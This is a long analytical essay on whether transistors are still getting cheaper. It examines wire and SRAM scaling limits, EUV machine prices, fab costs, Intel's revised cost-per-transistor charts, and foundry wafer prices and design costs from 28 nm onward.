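Wires benefit less from shrinking than transistors do. A wire that is 30% narrower and 30% thinner has half the cross-section, so its resistance per millimetre doubles. If the wire is also 30% shorter, its total resistance rises by 43% and its capacitance falls by 30%. The delay of a signal depends on the product of the two, so the signal takes just as long to cross the shorter wire. Designers can use wider wires or add amplifiers along the way, but both take up area.

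The real figures are worse, because copper wires need a lining that conducts poorly and does not shrink in proportion to the wire. Wong and colleagues describe a sharp rise in resistance below the 10 nm node. Imec, a Belgian research institute, expects chipmakers to start replacing the copper in the finest wires with ruthenium between the 1.4 nm and 1 nm nodes.

On-chip memory has also limited how much chips shrink. Processors keep data they are about to use in static random-access memory (SRAM), which can fill much of the chip. Vaidyanathan designed SRAM cells for IBM's 14 nm process and had them made and tested. They worked reliably but missed the target of halving their area from one node to the next. Over roughly the decade to 2019, carefully optimised SRAM cells shrank by about 35% every two years. If half of a chip is logic that shrinks by 50% and half is memory that shrinks by 35%,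 the whole chip shrinks by 42.5%.

Better design can recover some of this loss. Vaidyanathan built one memory block to suit a particular application, and it took up 25% less area than a conventional version. But engineers have to repeat this work for each kind of block, whereas a smaller cell saves area on every chip that uses it.

### EUV machines and their prices

One EUV exposure can replace several passes with the older machines, and the steps saved offset part of its cost. The standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33 and could in theory print lines 20 nm apart. A newer type, High-NA, has an aperture of 0.55 and a theoretical limit of 12 nm. Wong and colleagues put the practical limit for one exposure at about 16 nm, below which even the newest machines would need several passes.

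Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. A High-NA EUV machine costs up to $400 million, according to the Chinese financial news report *单台4亿美元光刻机获新买单* (金融界, 2026). ASML confirmed in July 2026 that Intel was the first company to ship a high-volume logic product made with one (Chen, 2026, *Intel qualifies High-NA EUV for Panther Lake*). Samsung plans to use the machines in volume from 2028 and TSMC from 2030. TSMC had held back because it thought the productivity gain did not justify the price. Ten High-NA machines were running at four customers by September 2026, according to Huang's *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (2026). Huang thinks adoption now depends on whether chipmakers can justify the added cost.

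Mack found that earlier lithography machines had sped up in step with their price. ASML has similarly tied price increases for its standard EUV machines to productivity. According to Shilov (2026), in *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools*, the company now also wants to charge for the machines' other advantages, and TSMC is reportedly unhappy about it. If prices rise faster than output, each exposure will cost more.

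### Factories and the companies that can afford them

In November 2026 TSMC filed plans for a $22.6 billion project in Texas to make chips at 2 nm or better from 2031. Tools and equipment account for $14 billion of the total (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). If TSMC spread that $14 billion over five years and the factory processed 30,000 wafers a month (an invented figure), the tools would add about $7,800 to the cost of each wafer.

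Factories have not become as expensive as Bell and Gray expected. Samsung announced a $14 billion factory in 2015. If costs doubled every three years, an equivalent factory in 2026 would cost nearly $180 billion. The comparison is rough because factories differ in size, and a larger one can cost more in total but make each wafer more cheaply.

A chipmaker needs several factories to compete. TSMC is planning at least four more 2 nm factories in a $100 billion expansion in Arizona, and expects to invest as much as $64 billion in 2026 alone, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). Even in 2014, Vaidyanathan cited an expected cost of more than $10 billion to develop and equip the 22 nm node, which was more than many companies could afford.

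The three companies now bringing High-NA machines into production, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, are the same three that Chiang counted as leading rivals in 2013. Rapidus, a Japanese company, is trying to join them by 2027 with one factory in Hokkaido. James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, calls Rapidus the first new leading-edge chipmaker in decades. In July 2026 it had EUV running and a 2 nm prototype, but no customer had committed to buying in volume. Memory production has also become concentrated. Flamm reports that by 2011 Samsung, Hynix and Micron had between 80 and 90% of world DRAM sales.

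### More researchers for each doubling

Keeping up with Moore's law also took a growing research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured it using the definition

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the number of transistors on a chip grew by a constant 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, the continuous rate that corresponds to a doubling every two years (ln 2 / 2 = 0.35). It estimates the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing the total by the average income of university-educated men, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. At that rate, research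 effort has to double about every ten years to maintain the same pace of growth.

Other ways of allocating the spending give a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Intel's alone is 347-fold, but this mostly reflects how small the company was in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they would overstate the fall if they had missed early spending by companies that later disappeared. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work. If this meant that output grew only with the number of researchers to the power of three quarters, the fall would be about ninefold. But any slowdown in Moore's law before 2014 would make the true fall larger, because the same researchers would have achieved less.

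A commentary, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, objects that the result should surprise nobody. Chips were by then some 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one had. Needing about 25 times as many researchers looks like a small increase by comparison. Bloom and colleagues instead count equal percentage improvements as equal progress, and say a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve. Their measure is more useful for the cost of a transistor, because a halving time also measures proportional change.

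Their figure implies that Moore's law depended on research budgets growing about 7% a year faster than wages. If budgets had only kept up with wages, progress would have slowed much earlier. The figure does not imply that research made each transistor more expensive, because the number of transistors sold grew far more than 18-fold.

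## Did the time for transistor cost to halve go from two years to three or four?

The best public evidence on the cost of a transistor comes from Intel, which for some years showed its investors how that cost changed from node to node. In a chart from 2012, the cost halves about every two years until late 2007 and every three and a half years after that. In a chart from 2015, which covers much of the same period, the cost takes 3.5 to 5.5 years to halve at almost every node. The charts differ on the early 2000s, but both show costs falling slowly from 2008 to 2012.

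### Two versions of the same history

Intel kept the dollar figures secret and gave each node's cost relative to that of an earlier node. Flamm read the values off both charts with software and dated each node by the quarter in which Intel launched its first processor on it. These annual falls and halving times follow from his readings:

| Move between nodes | Dates | Fall per year, 2012 chart | Halving time | Fall per year, 2015 chart | Halving time |
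|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 to 180 nm | 1995–1999 | 21% | 3.0 years | – | – |
| 180 to 130 nm | 1999–2001 | 32% | 1.8 years | – | – |
| 130 to 90 nm | 2001–2004 | 31% | 1.8 years | 12% | 5.4 years |
| 90 to 65 nm | 2004–2006 | 30% | 1.9 years | 16% | 4.1 years |
| 65 to 45 nm | 2006–2007 | 28% | 2.1 years | 18% | 3.5 years |
| 45 to 32 nm | 2007–2010 | 18% | 3.5 years | 14% | 4.5 years |
| 32 to 22 nm | 2010–2012 | 18% | 3.4 years | 13% | 5.0 years |
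| 22 to 14 nm | 2012–2014 | – | – | 19% | 3.3 years |

Between the 130 nm and 22 nm nodes, the cost of a transistor fell by a factor of 28 in the first chart and 5.6 in the second.

In *Investor Meeting 2012*, Smith (2012), then Intel's chief financial officer, used the 2012 chart to tell investors that the historical decline in cost per transistor was continuing. The chart plots cost against node instead of time, so it would not show a longer wait between nodes.

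The move from 130 nm to 90 nm is the hardest to compare. In the 2012 chart it includes the saving from larger wafers, because the 130 nm figure is for 200 mm wafers and the 90 nm figure for 300 mm. The 2015 chart does not give a wafer size, and Intel used both sizes at 130 nm. If that chart's 130 nm figure is for 300 mm wafers, the chart leaves the saving out. The starting date is also uncertain. Flamm uses early 2001 in one table and 2002 in another, and the later date would shorten the halving time from 5.4 years to 3.6.

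Starting the comparison at 90 nm avoids both problems. From early 2004 to late 2007, cost halved every 2.0 years in the 2012 chart and every 3.8 years in the 2015 chart. From late 2007 to the spring of 2012, it halved every 3.5 years in the 2012 chart and every 4.7 years in the 2015 chart. So costs fell more slowly after the 45 nm node in both charts, though the change is much larger in the 2012 chart.

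The causes of the slowdown also differ between the two charts. New nodes arrived every 2.25 years after 2007, compared with a little under two years before. In the 2015 chart, this longer wait explains most of the slowdown, because each node still cut the cost by 27 to 29%. In the 2012 chart, the longer wait alone would have raised the halving time only from 2.0 to 2.4 years. The rest of the slowdown came from the average cut per node shrinking from 48% to 36%.

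### Dearer wafers, smaller transistors

The 2015 chart has one advantage, which is that Intel split the cost of a transistor into processing cost per square millimetre and area per transistor, the two terms of the cost identity. The slides are in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2015), a filing with the US financial regulator. Flamm's readings, with 130 nm set to 1, are:

| Node | Processing cost per mm² | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
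|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90 nm | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 45 nm | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 22 nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Processing a square millimetre cost two and a half times as much at 14 nm as at 130 nm. The cost rose 9% at the 90 nm node, about 15% at each of the next three, 18% at 22 nm and 29% at 14 nm. Between 2004 and 2014 the area of a transistor halved every 2.8 years. Its cost would have halved just as quickly if processing costs had stayed constant, but because they rose, it halved every 4.0 years.

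At 14 nm the area of a transistor fell by about 52%, compared with 38% at earlier nodes, which more than offset the higher cost of the wafer. Holt (2016), in *Moore's Law*, credited the extra density to three-dimensional transistors and to printing layers in several passes, and argued that it had kept the historical decline in cost going. But that decline was already slow, because on Intel's slides a transistor historically cost about 0.69 times as much as at the previous node. At that rate, even with a new node every two years, the cost takes 3.7 years to halve.

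New nodes were still worth developing at this slower pace. In 2011 Intel estimated that ten years of manufacturing and process research would cost $302 billion if it stayed on the same process and $104 billion if it kept developing new ones. A 2015 update changed these figures to $270 billion and $116 billion, which reduced the saving from $198 billion to $154 billion. Intel appears to have put the break-even point at a fall of only 14% in the cost of a transistor per node. The estimates rest on theoretical assumptions, but they help explain why a chipmaker would keep paying for new nodes long after costs had stopped halving every two years.

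### Why the history changed

Intel had already revised its figures before 2015. Holt credits his version of the chart to an investor meeting in November 2014, and AnandTech's *Intel at ISSCC 2015* (2015) reports that Intel had shown graphs of cost per square millimetre and cost per transistor at a conference that year. Intel therefore revised a decade of its cost figures within about two and a half years. Flamm calls these revisions "quite dramatic", though companies routinely warn that their figures may change.

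He thinks that Intel had changed the way it measured density. It used to publish the number of transistors and the area of many of its processors, and dividing one by the other gives the average density of a real chip. Later it calculated density from idealised layouts. By 2017 its formula was

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate / area of the gate) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop / area of the flip-flop)

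A NAND gate is one of the simplest logic circuits, and a flip-flop is a larger circuit that stores one bit. The formula omits the chip's main blocks of memory and the space designers leave between circuits for wiring. Chips need more of that space as their wiring becomes more complex, so the formula can overstate how much denser they become.

Intel's claims about the 14 nm node are consistent with such a change. The 2015 breakdown implies that density rose 2.1-fold from 22 nm to 14 nm. At an event in 2017 Intel put the same gain at 2.5-fold, according to TOP500's *Intel Holds Pep Rally for Moore's Law*.

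But Flamm's explanation accounts for only part of the revision. Ignoring the growing space for wiring should make density appear to rise faster and costs to fall faster. This fits the recovery at 14 nm, but at the earlier nodes the 2015 chart shows costs falling more slowly than the 2012 chart does.

Memory, which is denser than logic, may explain the difference. A processor's average density rises when designers give more of its area to memory, even if neither the memory nor the logic has shrunk. A measure that assumes a fixed mix of circuits removes this gain. Intel was making this kind of correction in 2015. One slide in the filing gives the transistor density of actual products, the next is headed "Composition Matters", and the one after that gives densities "normalized for composition". These slides compare Intel with its rivals, so they do not prove that Intel corrected its cost history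 in the same way.

The size of the revision also suggests a disagreement about density. Between 90 nm and 22 nm, cost fell 8.9-fold in the 2012 chart and 3.8-fold in the 2015 chart, so the charts differ by a factor of 2.3. If one chart had transistor area halving at each of the four nodes and the other had it falling by 38%, they would differ by

(0.62 / 0.50)⁴ = 2.4

The two charts could therefore use the same processing costs and differ only in their assumptions about how much transistors shrank. In 2012 Smith's slides defined Moore's law as a doubling of transistors per square inch every two years, which is close to what the earlier chart requires.

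Neither chart is a plain record of what Intel spent. In the 2015 version, area falls by the same 38% at five nodes in a row. Flamm finds this puzzling and suspects that Intel drew a long-run trend instead of averaging factory data. Intel labelled the chart an estimate. The 2012 version looks less like a rule of thumb because, combined with the later processing costs, it implies that area fell by 57% at the 65 nm node but by 44% at 32 nm.

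Intel had reported to three economists that the cost of a transistor fell by a steady 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. This supports the 2012 chart, which shows a fall of 31% a year from 2001 to 2006. The 2015 chart shows a fall of only 13% a year over the same period.

### The density of real chips

Chip density is a useful check because anyone can calculate it from published transistor counts and chip sizes. *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) uses the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild and then from Intel. Density doubled every 17 months at first and every 33 months from 1973.

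The second figure is slower than Moore's two years because chips were also growing. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every 25 months, while the area of a chip doubled every 8.3 years, or about 100 months. The growth rate of density is the difference between the other two:

1/25 − 1/100 = 1/33

A steady 33-month doubling fits the later data poorly, though, because every chip after 1999 is denser than it predicts. Burg and Ausubel got a better fit from six waves of growth. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for three or more. Their statistical test favours the waves even after penalising the extra parameters, but they acknowledge a risk of overfitting.

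The fifth wave was centred on 1999 and took 4.9 years to go from 10% to 90% complete. The sixth and last was centred on 2008 and took 9.5 years. Burg and Ausubel also found that the average transistor had been shrinking more slowly since 2000.

Their fitted curves allow a rough comparison with Intel's charts. Density levelled off at about 650,000 transistors per square millimetre after the fifth wave and at nearly 10 million after the sixth, a 15-fold rise. The sixth wave was 90% complete about 11 years after the fifth reached that point, so density doubled roughly every 2.9 years. Intel's 2015 breakdown shows an 11-fold rise in density over nearly the same period, from 130 nm to 22 nm. Halving the area at each of the five nodes would have given a 32-fold rise, so the increase in real chips was closer to Intel's 2015 figures.

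This is evidence against the 2012 chart. If transistors became 28 times cheaper while density rose only 15-fold, the cost of processing each square millimetre of working chip must have fallen by almost half. Larger wafers might have cut that cost by a third, but the processing cost rose at every later node.

A 15-fold rise in density and Intel's 1.9-fold rise in processing costs imply that a transistor became nearly eight times cheaper, with its cost halving every 3.8 years. Including a one-time saving of a third from the larger wafers shortens this to 3.2 years. Both estimates fall between the two charts' averages of 2.3 and 4.5 years for 2001 to 2012. They rely on smoothed curves and cannot show when the pace changed, but they make it doubtful that cost halved every two years throughout the period.

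The record ends in 2013 because Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip sizes the following year. Later evidence on density is consistent with a slow pace. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) puts the doubling time at more than three years. For the foundry TSMC, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists theoretical density increases of 88%, 74% and 82% at earlier nodes, but only 30% (little more than a third of a doubling) for an improved 3 nm process due in 2023 and a little over 10% for 2 nm.

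### The promised recovery and the 10 nm delay

In 2015 Intel expected the 10 nm node to cut the cost of a transistor by 41%, the largest reduction at any node in that chart. EEJournal (2017) reported that Intel forecast costs below the historical trend at 10 nm, 7 nm and 5 nm, using graphs with no scale on the vertical axis. Intel also said the nodes would arrive at three-year intervals.

At that interval, a 41% reduction per node halves the cost of a transistor every 3.9 years. Halving it every two years would take a 65% reduction per node, so Intel could have kept its promise on cost without returning to the old pace.

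The 10 nm node then arrived late. Intel had moved it from 2016 to late 2017, according to *The Death of Moore's Law* (2016). In April 2018 Flamm reported that Intel now expected it no earlier than the end of that year. In August 2018 Intel postponed volume manufacturing to late 2019, more than five years after its first 14 nm processor. The annual fall in cost depends heavily on which of these dates one uses:

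| Arrival of 10 nm | Years after 14 nm | Fall in cost per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 2.25 | 21% | 2.9 years |
| Late 2017 | 3.25 | 15% | 4.2 years |
| Late 2019 | 5.25 | 9.7% | 6.8 years |

Flamm's published table gives 21% for late 2017, but that rate fits only the 2016 date. The discrepancy matters because at 15% a year the recovery had already disappeared before the last two years of delay.

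Until then Intel had made the two-year cycle part of its marketing, calling it "tick-tock" from 2007. In a "tick" it moved an existing processor design to a new node, and in the "tock" a year later it introduced a new design on the same node. TechCentral.ie's *Intel looks to catch up with Moore’s Law again* (2015) described the loss of this rhythm as an embarrassment that Intel was trying to fix. Intel officially gave up tick-tock in its 2016 annual report, and in 2017 it admitted that "the time between nodes has lengthened".

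Holt had objected that new nodes never arrived at regular intervals, and that the gap between them ranged from one to five years before the two-year cycle. But a 41% saving over five years is a slow decline in cost, however irregular the earlier gaps were.

Trying to make up for slower nodes with extra density may have contributed to the delay. Mistry (2017), in *Technology and Manufacturing Day*, claimed that Intel's 10 nm process had the tightest transistor and wire spacing in the world and made full use of printing layers in several passes. EUV was not yet in mass production, so Intel had to achieve this spacing with older machines.

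Even the 9.7% figure assumes that a 10 nm transistor cost as little in 2019 as Intel had predicted in 2015, despite the trouble Intel had in making it. On the other hand, 14 nm transistors probably became cheaper during the wait for 10 nm as yields improved, and a comparison of nodes at launch misses such gains. Flamm found no new public figures from Intel on its manufacturing costs after late 2017, so neither effect can be measured.

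Yields also give reason to doubt the recovery at 14 nm. In November 2015, more than a year after the first 14 nm processor, Intel's slides showed 14 nm yields still catching up with those at 22 nm. If 14 nm reached the cost shown for it a year after launch, while 22 nm had reached its own on time, the cost of a transistor fell by 14% a year instead of 19%, and there was no recovery.

Intel's delay does not measure the whole industry's pace. In early 2017, TSMC was reportedly making chips for Apple on a process it called 10 nm, although many in the industry considered this only half a node ahead of Intel's 14 nm. Over the two nodes after 22 nm, counting to late 2019, Intel's cost per transistor halved every 5.1 years on average.

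### When did the slowdown begin?

The best-supported date for the start of the slowdown is the end of 2007. Transistor costs fell more slowly after the 45 nm node in both of Intel's charts, and in the 2012 chart the halving time rises from about 2 years to 3.5. This is the strongest evidence that the halving time rose to three or four years.

The case for an earlier date, in the first half of the 2000s, depends on the 2015 chart. From around 2001 to 2005, that chart contradicts the 35% annual fall that Intel reported to the three economists, so combining the two sources is a weak basis for dating the slowdown to around 2001. The density record makes an earlier slowdown plausible but doesn't settle the date.

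The Intel figures that Flamm reproduces do not support his statement that costs kept falling rapidly until roughly 2012. By then, Intel's costs had been falling at the slower rate for more than four years. The 2012 date better fits the complaints of foundry customers, which were about the prices they paid.

A second slowdown at Intel began after 2014, when the wait for a new node grew from about two years to five. Based on Intel's own cost forecast, the best estimate of the halving time for its transistor cost from 2014 to 2019 is nearly seven years, rather than three or four.

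## Have transistors become any cheaper since the 28-nanometre generation?

For companies that buy chips from foundries, transistors have become somewhat cheaper since the 28 nm node, which entered mass production around 2012, but the cost has fallen very slowly. It has hardly changed since the 5 nm node of 2020, and a transistor probably costs more at 2 nm than at 3 nm. This evidence is weaker than Intel's charts because TSMC doesn't publish its prices, so nearly every figure is an analyst's estimate or a press report.

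The arithmetic behind all of them is the same. From one node to the next,

new cost / old cost = (new wafer price / old) / (new density / old × new yield / old)

If the yield stays the same, a transistor gets cheaper only when density rises faster than the price of a wafer. By October 2025 wafer costs were rising faster than density, according to the analyst G. Dan Hutcheson in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*. He had championed Moore's law for more than 40 years and declared it dead for this reason.

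### The case that 28 nm was the last cheap node

Handel Jones, who runs the consultancy International Business Strategies, projected as early as March 2012 that a logic gate (a small circuit of a few transistors) would cost more at 20 nm and 16/14 nm than at earlier nodes. He repeated the projection in *FinFETs Not the Best Silicon Road* (Jones, 2014). At an industry meeting in January 2014, he put the cost of a wafer at about $2,600 for 28 nm, $3,200 for 20 nm and $4,000 for 16/14 nm, according to Pete's Posts' *High cost per wafer, long design cycles may delay 20nm and beyond* (2014).

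Those wafer costs rise by only 54% over two nodes, so the cost of a gate would rise only if the number of working gates on a wafer grew by less than 54%. Two full shrinks would quadruple that number. Jones expected much less growth because design tools could not fill the available area with gates and leaky transistors would make too many chips fail. But the accounts of his charts don't give the yields or the use of area that he assumed, and the result depends on them.

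The best-known version of the claim comes from Zvi Or-Bach (2014), who used Jones's calculation and added an argument about memory. On an average chip of the time, on-chip memory (SRAM) took up more than 65% of the area, and input, output and analog circuits more than 10%. Or-Bach cited a chart on which logic becomes four times as dense between 28 nm and 16/14 nm, while memory that still performs decently becomes only 1.1 times as dense. If the analog part does not shrink at all, the same chip at 16/14 nm needs

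0.65/1.1 + 0.10 + 0.25/4 = 0.75

of its old area. On wafers that cost 54% more, it would be 16% dearer. The assumption about memory decides the matter. If memory had shrunk by 35% per node, roughly what carefully optimised cells achieved in that decade, the chip would need 0.44 of its old area and would be a third cheaper.

Both men were forecasting, since nobody was yet making 16/14 nm chips for outside customers in volume. Jones expected volume production to begin in late 2016 or early 2017, more than a year later than it did. Both men also had alternatives to promote. Or-Bach's company, MonolithIC 3D, develops chips with transistors in several layers. Jones favoured FD-SOI, a type of flat transistor built on special wafers. A poster in the AnandTech forum thread *Handel Jones* traced one of his charts to a white paper on the website of Soitec, which makes those wafers.

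Jones soon softened his view. In *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs* (2015), he expected the 10 nm node to bring large benefits again. That August, he wrote in his white paper *Semiconductor Industry from 2015 to 2025* that costs would be lower at 10 nm and 7 nm only if yields were high.

Milind Shah of Google repeated the claim in December 2023, in a short course at IEDM, a conference on transistor technology. Shah wrote on a slide that "Transistor cost scaling (0.7X) stalled at 28 nm and remains flat". The 0.7 means that each node used to cut the cost by 30%, close to the historical ratio on Intel's slides. Shah also charted the cost of 100 million gates relative to 28 nm, and Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes that cost as flat or even rising.

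News sites took this from an article Or-Bach wrote in Semiconductor Digest, but presented it as independent confirmation of his claim. *Cost of transistors* redraws a chart from the chip designer Marvell's 2020 investor day, in which the cost per 100 million gates also stops falling at 28 nm. Marvell and Google both buy from foundries, so the charts probably reflect prices that customers paid. But the published accounts give no source, product or yield for either chart, and both could be based on the same consultant's estimates.

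Flamm reports that Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom all complained publicly that their manufacturing costs were falling more slowly or not at all. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm node for their graphics chips and stayed at 28 nm from 2011 to 2016. Even the director of foundry marketing at Samsung, which sells chip manufacturing, said in 2015 that transistors had become more expensive at 14 nm and that the trend would continue.

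### Estimates that still show a fall

Intel, however, reported that its own transistor costs kept falling through 14 nm. GlobalFoundries, then a large American foundry, published its manufacturing costs in 2015, without the rise that appears in Jones's charts. A year earlier, Or-Bach had used another GlobalFoundries chart as proof that smaller transistors now brought "negative returns".

The most detailed public estimate for TSMC is in CSET's *AI Chips* (2020), a report from a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET estimated how much TSMC had invested in equipment and buildings for each wafer it could process in a year, and how much of that value was used up in 2020. In TSMC's accounts for 2004 to 2018, depreciation made up 24.93% of revenue, so CSET divided by that share to get a price:

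| Node | Start of mass production | Capital used up per wafer in 2020 | Wafer price | Price of the same large chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | 2015 | $993 | $3,984 | $331 |
| 10 nm | 2017 | $1,494 | $5,992 | $274 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $2,330 | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $4,235 | $16,988 | $238 |

The last column holds the number of transistors constant, so it tracks the price of a transistor. That price falls by 30% from 16/12 nm to 7 nm and then rises by 2%. All the prices are for 2020, when the older nodes had already lost much of their book value, so the table compares a buyer's options in that year rather than showing how prices changed over time.

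The trade press took the last wafer price to mean that TSMC charges $17,000 for a 5 nm wafer, and the claim was widely repeated. In *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020), Scotten Jones, whose company IC Knowledge sells cost models to the industry, found that CSET's prices were too low at old nodes and too high at 5 nm. CSET wrote off 25.29% of the remaining capital each year. TSMC writes off equipment in equal parts over five years and buildings over ten, or a little under 20% of the original investment each year.

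Whether transistors seem to get cheaper can depend on how depreciation is calculated. If CSET's depreciation is replaced with a flat 20% and nothing else changes, the price of a 7 nm wafer rises to about $11,400 and that of a 5 nm wafer falls to $13,400. The same chip then costs $285 at 7 nm and $188 at 5 nm, a fall of a third, where CSET had a small rise. These figures are not a better estimate than CSET's, since Scotten Jones also rejects the assumption that depreciation is the same share of the price at every node. He did not publish his own prices in the article.

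*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, gives estimates relative to 12 nm:

| Node | Wafer price | Area per transistor | Transistor cost, as given | Wafer price × area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The published cost at 3 nm is half that at 12 nm but only 4% below that at 5 nm. The last column, the product of the two before it, should match the published cost, but it keeps falling. The published areas probably cover only logic, and real chips shrink less.

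The research firm IC Insights found that foundries earned slightly more than twice as much per wafer at 20 nm and below as at 28 nm. This figure combines every node from 20 nm down to the newest in 2018, so it makes the rise in wafer prices look more sudden than it was. EEJournal's *Costs for Sub-20nm Wafers put Another Nail in Moore's Law's Coffin* (2018) took the increase as the end of Moore's law, but transistor density also more than doubled across those nodes.

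### Design and masks

Flamm thinks the charts of rising and falling costs can both be right because they include different costs. GlobalFoundries gave the cost of processing silicon. Handel Jones's charts probably include what the customer spends on designing the chip and buying the masks to print it, before the first wafer is made.

These fixed costs grew quickly. A mask set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nm in 2001 and an estimated $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. The research firm Gartner put the design cost of an advanced chip at under $30 million for 90 nm, $170 million for 32/28 nm and $270 million for 16/14 nm. Handel Jones gave a higher figure of $450 million to $500 million for a smartphone processor at 16/14 nm. He reckoned that a chip has to bring in ten times its design cost, or at least $4.5 billion here, which few companies could expect.

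Take Gartner's design costs and Jones's wafer costs, with $14 million for masks at 14 nm and an assumed $5 million at 28 nm. Suppose that density doubles between the two nodes, so that a product that would fill 5,000 wafers at 28 nm needs only 2,500 at 14 nm:

| | 5,000 wafers at 28 nm | 2,500 wafers at 14 nm | 100,000 wafers at 28 nm | 50,000 wafers at 14 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | $13 million | $10 million | $260 million | $200 million |
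| Design and masks | $175 million | $284 million | $175 million | $284 million |
| Total | $188 million | $294 million | $435 million | $484 million |

In both cases the wafers for the newer chip cost 23% less. But once design and masks are included, each transistor costs the customer 56% more at 14 nm for the smaller product and 11% more for the larger one. The newer node is cheaper only for products that would fill more than about 180,000 wafers at 28 nm.

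Intel is far beyond that point. It sold perhaps 300 million to 400 million processors in 2014, and it makes scores of models from a single design by switching features on or off at the end of production. If each wafer held 500 chips, a number made up for illustration, Intel's output would fill at least 600,000 wafers. Flamm counts 5,000 wafers per mask set as a fairly high volume for other companies. This difference may be why Intel went on describing falling costs while many foundry customers saw none. The cost of masks also explains a revival of old factories. Low-volume designs moved back to older nodes, where masks are cheap, and in 2016 analysts expected the capacity of factories using 200 mm wafers to grow almost 20% by 2020.

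Flamm's explanation is a guess about what Handel Jones counted, and Jones's January 2014 talk gives some reason to doubt it. In the talk, Jones treated design cost as a separate problem and explained the cost of a gate by wafer cost, unused area and yield. Fixed costs certainly made new nodes less attractive to small customers, but pessimism about yields may account for more of the charts than fixed costs do.

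### What the maker spends and what the buyer pays

A foundry's costs and its prices also change at different times. When a node is new, the foundry is still writing off the cost of its machines. Once it has finished, after about five years, the cost of making a wafer drops by more than half, according to Scotten Jones. Foundries keep part of that saving, so their margins are lower on new nodes and higher on old ones. A transistor on an old node therefore keeps getting cheaper to make, but its price falls by less.

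Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reported in June 2026 that TSMC would raise prices by roughly 5 to 10% on its 7 nm node and all newer ones, which together bring in three quarters of its wafer revenue. The rise applies even to 7 nm, where the earliest machines went into production in 2018 and TSMC should have finished paying for them around 2023. Culpium's unnamed sources said that managers, after seeing how much memory makers were earning, had told staff to find ways to charge more. TSMC replied that it does not comment on prices and that its pricing is "strategic, not opportunistic". Culpium estimates that an average rise of 5% would add at least two percentage points to TSMC's gross margin for the year.

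### Two chips of the same size

Comparing two Nvidia graphics chips gives a rough check on the dispute. The GK104, which TSMC made at 28 nm, came out in 2012 with 3.5 billion transistors. The AD104, made about eleven years later on a version of the 5 nm process, has 35 billion. Both chips measure about 294 square millimetres, so density rose tenfold.

PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* used these chips to question Shah's claim. If the cost of a transistor had not changed, Nvidia would be paying ten times as much for the newer chip, yet graphics cards have not become nearly ten times as expensive. But silicon is a small part of the price of a card, which weakens the objection. About 200 chips of this size fit on a wafer. At $3,000 a wafer, each chip costs $15 before allowing for faulty ones. If that rose tenfold to $150, the chip could still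 go into a card that sells for several hundred dollars.

Wafer prices are a better test. According to HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*, a TSMC wafer cost $2,000 at 90 nm in 2004 and $3,000 at 28 nm in 2014. Prices then rose much faster, to $6,000 at 10 nm, $10,000 at 7 nm and $16,000 at 5 nm, with two years between these nodes. The research group Epoch AI uses a middle estimate of $18,500 per wafer for the 4 nm version of the 5 nm process.

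If a 28 nm wafer cost between $2,600 and $3,000 and the newer one between $16,000 and $18,500, the wafer price rose 5.3 to 7.1 times. Density rose tenfold, so the cost of a transistor fell by 29 to 47% in eleven years. At that rate, it halves every 12 to 22 years. A 28 nm wafer probably cost more in 2012 than in 2014, which would make the fall larger. But part of the tenfold density gain comes from the AD104 devoting more of its area to dense memory, so the fall for a comparable design would be smaller.

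So Shah's "flat" is slightly too strong for a buyer as large as Nvidia, but it is nearly right when compared with the 30% cut that every node used to bring.

### From 7 nm to 3 nm

Density is as uncertain as price. TSMC advertised 84% more logic per square millimetre at 5 nm than at 7 nm, but the technology site Angstronomics later calculated the gain at about 52% (Patel and Ahmad, 2022, *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*). With the price of a wafer rising from $10,000 to $16,000, a transistor becomes 13% cheaper by TSMC's figure but 5% more expensive by the lower one.

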